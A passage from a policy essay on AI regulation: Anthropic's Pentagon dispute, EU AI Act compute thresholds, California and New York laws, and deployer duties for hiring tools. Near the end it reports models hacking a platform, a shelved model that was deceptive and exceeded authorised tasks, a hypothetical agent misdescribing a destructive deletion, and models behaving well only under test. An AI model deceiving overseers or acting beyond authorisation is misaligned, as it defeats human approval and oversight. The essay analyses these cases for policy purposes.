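On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. He based this forecast on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which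 the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The two appeals courts could therefore still reach conflicting rulings, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

### Who should set the limits

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote the only outside brief filed in Washington in support of the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In a statement from the institute, he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The problem would also grow with the number of vendors. If an operation used models from four vendors, each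 with its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to check four policies before acting.

This is a good argument for refusing to buy on Anthropic's terms, and Lin agreed that the department could choose another vendor. It is a much weaker argument for the punishments that followed. The department replied that ending its own contract would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with subcontractors.

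Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails. A warning that Claude cannot reliably choose targets is like Tesla's instruction to use Autosteer only on highways, and a supplier should be free to refuse to sell to a customer who would ignore such a warning.

The surveillance restriction depends less on technical knowledge. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was that the law permits too much. Engineers have no special authority on what the law should permit. The company can still refuse to take part, as any business can, but it has a weaker claim to decide what the government may do with someone else's model.

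### Private promises against a public customer

The dispute shows that a usage commitment can do little when the customer is a state. Anthropic could not detect or stop a breach, and its remaining remedy, a lawsuit, would have depended on facts the government could keep secret.

The government could also make refusal expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its July agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so even a $2 billion loss would have been 20 times that. Anthropic made this estimate while seeking relief in court, and it included effects of the orders that Lin struck down. But a vendor deciding whether to resist would have to consider every measure the government might take, including those a court might later reverse.

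Competition weakened the commitment further, because the department could turn to other suppliers for AI to use in surveillance or autonomous weapons. Such a restriction protects the public only if every capable vendor insists on it. Vendors have less reason to insist after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which the trade association CCIA argues widens the range of activities that count as a supply chain risk (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

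A statute would work much better. Congress could forbid specified kinds of AI surveillance of Americans, or require a person to approve each lethal strike. Such a law would apply whichever model the military used, and it would meet Thayer's objection because elected legislators would have set the limit. It would also make the "any lawful use" term more restrictive, since the contract would not cover the uses Congress had forbidden.

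Enforcement would still be difficult because the executive branch would be the first to interpret the law, and much of the evidence would be classified. But inspectors general and congressional committees can obtain classified records, and Anthropic cannot. The larger problem is that Congress may not act. Until it does, a vendor's refusal can at least draw public attention to a use the law has not addressed, as Anthropic's did.

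A vendor's freedom to refuse is therefore worth protecting, without giving the vendor control over military operations. Congress could change "any person" in Section 4713 to "an adversary", the term it used in Section 3252, and state that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. The department could still decline to buy from a vendor over its terms, but it could no longer use that disagreement to exclude the vendor from other companies' defence work.

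## Rules on model capability, and the European law that uses both

Capability rules apply while a developer is still training and testing a model, whereas a statute on military surveillance would govern how officials use the finished one. The European Union, California and New York have all passed capability rules, and all three laws use the amount of training computation to determine which models are covered. The EU's AI Act also regulates deployment conditions by requiring customers to follow a vendor's instructions. Most of its deployment rules do not apply until December 2027.

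### Counting training operations

A developer trains a language model by repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts text well. Regulators measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion.

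Only the larger of those two runs exceeds the training threshold in the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page in its online edition of the Act, the strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission says this threshold is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far, and that training such a model costs tens of millions.

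Computation is therefore only imperfect evidence of capability. A developer may contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk, and it must change the threshold when technical progress requires it.

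### What the three laws require

Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that they must notify the Commission when they are developing such a model, even if they intend to release it as open source. The Act also requires developers to give companies that build on their models documentation that includes any acceptable use policy.

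California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

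The original bill for New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million |
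| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

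The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state law gives officials. But SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety promises. A company may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### Risks that exist before release

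Supporters of capability rules can point to dangers that arise before any customer changes a setting. A spy who steals a model's parameters can run it without the vendor's safeguards. A developer can also lose control of a model that its own staff are running. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A rule about the settings customers receive would not cover a model the developer has not yet supplied to anyone.

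Some information also exists only at the start of the supply chain. Reed and colleagues observe that companies tend not to pass on what they know about risks, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. A clinic using a medical app can't reasonably test whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen. The developer can test that once, before thousands of products come to depend on the model. If the developer then releases the parameters for anyone to download, its licence is almost the only way it can still set conditions on the model's use.

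Damages are also a weak deterrent here, because a harm of the size that SB 53 describes could bankrupt the developer responsible.

### Computation as a proxy

The easiest objection to these laws is that they measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that capability increasingly depends on what happens after training. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. The developer can also connect a modest model to tools and a lasting memory, or compress a large model to run on ordinary computers.

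Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a powerful model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand an already trained model, or spend more computation each time the model answers. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would ordinarily take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation when it answers. That model would be below the threshold in all three laws. Sara Hooker, whom Ansari also cites, goes further and argues that more computation sometimes raises risk and sometimes lowers it.

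Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would hold even if capability could be measured perfectly, because if harm depends on the setting, as in their phishing email example, a precise score for the model still leaves out most of what matters. The cases in housing, health insurance and driving support this. RealPage's software, nH Predict and the 2019 version of Tesla Autopilot almost certainly took far less than 10²⁵ operations to train, and none of them was a general-purpose model, so a law that covered only the most capable models would not have applied to them.

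These objections are much stronger against using computation to decide which models are safe than against using it to decide which developers must run tests. Ansari accepts thresholds as a first screen. Bommasani and colleagues call them "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that governments be able to adjust the number or replace computation with another measure, such as the number of users. The EU's version is more flexible than the American ones because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, which might take a year or more to act.

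Narayanan and Kapoor also want developers and outside testers to check models for dangerous abilities, as an early warning that lets people strengthen defences elsewhere before attackers catch up. They disagree with supporters of capability rules mainly about what should follow a worrying result. A safeguard in the model still makes sense where the model's refusal can prevent a harm that thousands of downstream businesses would otherwise each have to guard against.

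### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would trigger regulation based on a company's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research. Poor security and careless internal use are organisational failings that may not be traceable to any one model. The law would also still cover a company that found a way to build powerful models with less training.

SB 53's revenue test is partly based on this approach, but revenue is a poor substitute for spending. A start-up that spent $2 billion on research and earned $50 million from customers would meet a spending test but escape most of the statute's duties, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world.

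Neither test would apply to a company like naviHealth, whose alleged problem was a staff target, not advanced research. Rules for the largest developers can address what happens inside their laboratories, but the businesses that use their products need separate rules.

### What the vendor says a system is for

The other half of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems and starts from each system's intended purpose, which is the use that the vendor (the Act's term is "provider") specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Because sales materials count, a vendor can't advertise a product for one purpose and then disclaim that purpose in the manual.

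The Act lists purposes that normally make a system high-risk, including recruiting staff, deciding who is creditworthy and pricing health insurance for individuals. Recommending rents is not on the list, so these duties would not apply to software like RealPage's, although European competition law still could.

A vendor has an obvious reason to describe its product as less sensitive than it is. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, deals with one version of this problem. It excludes systems that serve only convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if the vendor labels it a convenience feature. For most other systems, the Act relies on transferring responsibility to customers who depart from the stated purpose.

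### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose the storage company with forty sites operates in Europe and buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. According to the instructions, the tool is for ranking applicants for site jobs and is unreliable for people returning from a long career break. The instructions also require a recruiter to read every application scoring below 40 before the company rejects it.

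Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. The recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limitations, interpret a score, disregard or reverse it, and stop the tool safely. The vendor must also enable her to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much.

The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the storage company to use the tool as the instructions direct. If 120 of 200 applications score below 40 and each takes three minutes to read, the recruiter needs six hours to read them. Head office might prefer to reject all 120 automatically, but that would break the law as well as the vendor's terms. A regulator could fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, even if the vendor did not complain for fear of losing a customer. This corrects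 the main weakness of an ordinary usage policy, which is that it depends on the vendor's willingness to enforce it.

Whatever the instructions say, the company must also tell applicants that it is using the tool and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the tool and inform the vendor and the regulator.

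Head office could also leave the recruiter in charge but require her to agree with the score in 95 per cent of cases. The Act does not mention such requirements, but it requires overseers to have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and a recruiter who risks discipline for disagreeing arguably has no real authority to disagree. The company could cite its freedom under the Act to organise its own staff, but that freedom exists for the purpose of carrying out the vendor's oversight measures, so it is a weak excuse for undermining them. A patient's relatives would have a better argument under the Act's wording than under the American rules on who must sign a denial of care.

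The arrangement depends heavily on the vendor's instructions. If they had allowed automatic rejection below 40, the duty to follow them would not have helped the 120 applicants. The vendor would still have to satisfy Article 14, and the EU's data protection law separately restricts important decisions that software makes alone. But the AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

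### The limits of being aware

The provision on automation bias may do little to help the recruiter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on vendors does not adequately address bias caused by a system's design and the context in which people use it. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce.

A vendor could display "Scores may be wrong" above every application and argue that the recruiter was aware of the danger. Even if she was, after five hours of reading she might still reject a good applicant because the score was 12. Her employer sets her workload, but the Act expressly mentions automation bias only in the vendor's duties.

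Regulators would learn more by testing what overseers do. They could place 20 strong applications with falsely low scores among the 120 and count how many the recruiter finds. If she found only three, the oversight would not be effective, however clear the warning was.

### When the deployer changes the purpose

Instead of buying a hiring tool, the storage company might start ranking applicants with a writing assistant it already has, which the vendor supplies for answering customers' emails. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider. The storage company would then have to manage the risks, prepare technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It would also take on these duties if it put its own name on a high-risk tool or substantially modified one.

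Switching on an automatic mode that the vendor had built and assessed would probably not count as a substantial modification. The argument that the company had made such a modification would be stronger if it wrote its own program to send rejections without review. Guidance may settle some of these questions. In June, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

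The writing assistant's vendor is no longer responsible as the provider of the ranking system, but it must help the storage company comply. The July amendments to the Act specify that this help includes enough documentation to assess compliance, a warning about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing, and they add fines for refusing. These duties address the problem Reed and colleagues describe, in which knowledge stays with one company in the chain.

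However, the vendor owes none of this help if it "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in a usage policy could be enough, and the vendor does not have to check whether customers obey it. Nearly every vendor of a general assistant has reason to add that sentence.

The exception is defensible for a vendor that never wanted its email assistant used in hiring decisions. It may also push employers towards tools designed and tested for recruitment. But if managers use the assistant anyway, the exception does nothing for applicants and leaves the new provider without information it needs to protect them. The exception would be fairer if a vendor lost it by continuing to serve customers it knew were using the assistant to rank applicants.

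A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. It has no exception for vendors that rule out high-risk use. It is unclear whether the email assistant's vendor would have to sign one.

### The dates now in force

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendments postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would depend on were not ready.

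| Part of the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

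Europe's rules on models will thus have applied for 28 months before its rules on hiring tools do. Many existing tools will be exempt for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The regulation does not say whether a new default counts as a significant change. Changing the default from "recruiter decides" to "reject automatically" should count, since it could affect applicants more than a new model would.

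### A ban that combines capability with safeguards

The newest prohibition on the list combines the Act's two approaches, since it considers both a system's intended purpose and its capabilities. It covers systems that vendors intend for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems built for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, and the vendor has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

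Under the second test, a vendor may develop a model that can make these images but may not put it on the market without safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting use and detecting abuse, so a vendor can combine measures in the model with conditions on its use. When someone finds a way past the safeguards, the vendor must respond.

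The European wording is more workable than the test in California's vetoed bill on companion chatbots, because a vendor can meet it by taking adequate precautions. Companies will argue over which precautions are reasonable, especially for open-weight models, whose users can remove many safeguards. The approach also requires vendors to recognise the harmful output, so it would work poorly for phishing emails.

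### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods.

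A smaller discovery had come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could explain both openly.

A rule on defaults could not have affected the December discovery, because it involved no customer, product or setting. Such a rule would become useful if the companies released the models. The companies say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A legislature could require that restriction as a default and let vetted researchers apply for an exception. The companies are also strengthening safeguards on their internal models, which a rule about customers' settings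 would not cover.

Existing capability rules might not have done much more. The European text is difficult to apply to unreleased models, so a developer could reasonably be unsure when its duties begin. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research or development. But the European Commission expects developers to notify it while they are still building one of the most capable models, and its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exemption for purely internal use does not cover these models.

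SB 53 covers internal use mainly through periodic summaries. Its faster reporting deadlines apply to incidents such as a harmful loss of control, but probably not to the discovery of a mathematical weakness. The companies' statement describes prompt reports to the government but mentions no law that required them. Lawmakers should fill this gap with a narrow rule requiring developers to tell a designated agency, in confidence and within days, when their models find a serious weakness in widely used security technology.

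Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about where most of the protection has to come from, because banks, governments and software companies have to replace the vulnerable methods themselves. Testing the models gave them a warning, but it is useful only if they act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot fix the mathematical weakness by restricting their own models, and both companies point out that other laboratories are also making progress. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports the restrictions on their research and their decision to bring their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

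### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

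Deployment conditions could have reduced the second problem, whether or not the model was honest. If OpenAI had released the model as an agent, a sandbox could have blocked many unauthorised actions, and a narrow login could have kept the model away from files it did not need.

An approval prompt is much less dependable when the model is deceptive. If an agent is about to delete a shared folder but tells the user it is removing temporary files, a careful person might well approve. The surrounding program could write the description from the command itself, which would help with simple actions but would not expose a false summary of a long document or a misleading report that tests had passed. Delaying the release of a model with this defect was safer than relying on customers to supervise it.

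The decision seems to have depended on OpenAI's own standards. In Europe, the company would have had to assess and reduce serious risks from the model, and the Commission could have restricted it. Under SB 53, California could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million if releasing the model had broken OpenAI's published safety framework, but that would hardly deter a company of its size. If the framework did not cover the kind of deception that the tests found, the law would not have hindered the release.

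OpenAI had treated the preceding model, Astra, differently. At the start of September it said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially get the model's most powerful abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI used a capability test to decide how to release the model. A statute could require this by making vendors keep dangerous features off for ordinary customers once a model crosses a set threshold.

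Such a statute would need independent testers, because a developer wanting to sell the features widely would have a reason to test less thoroughly for danger. It would also work better for hacking ability than for deception. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and reach customers with every feature switched on.
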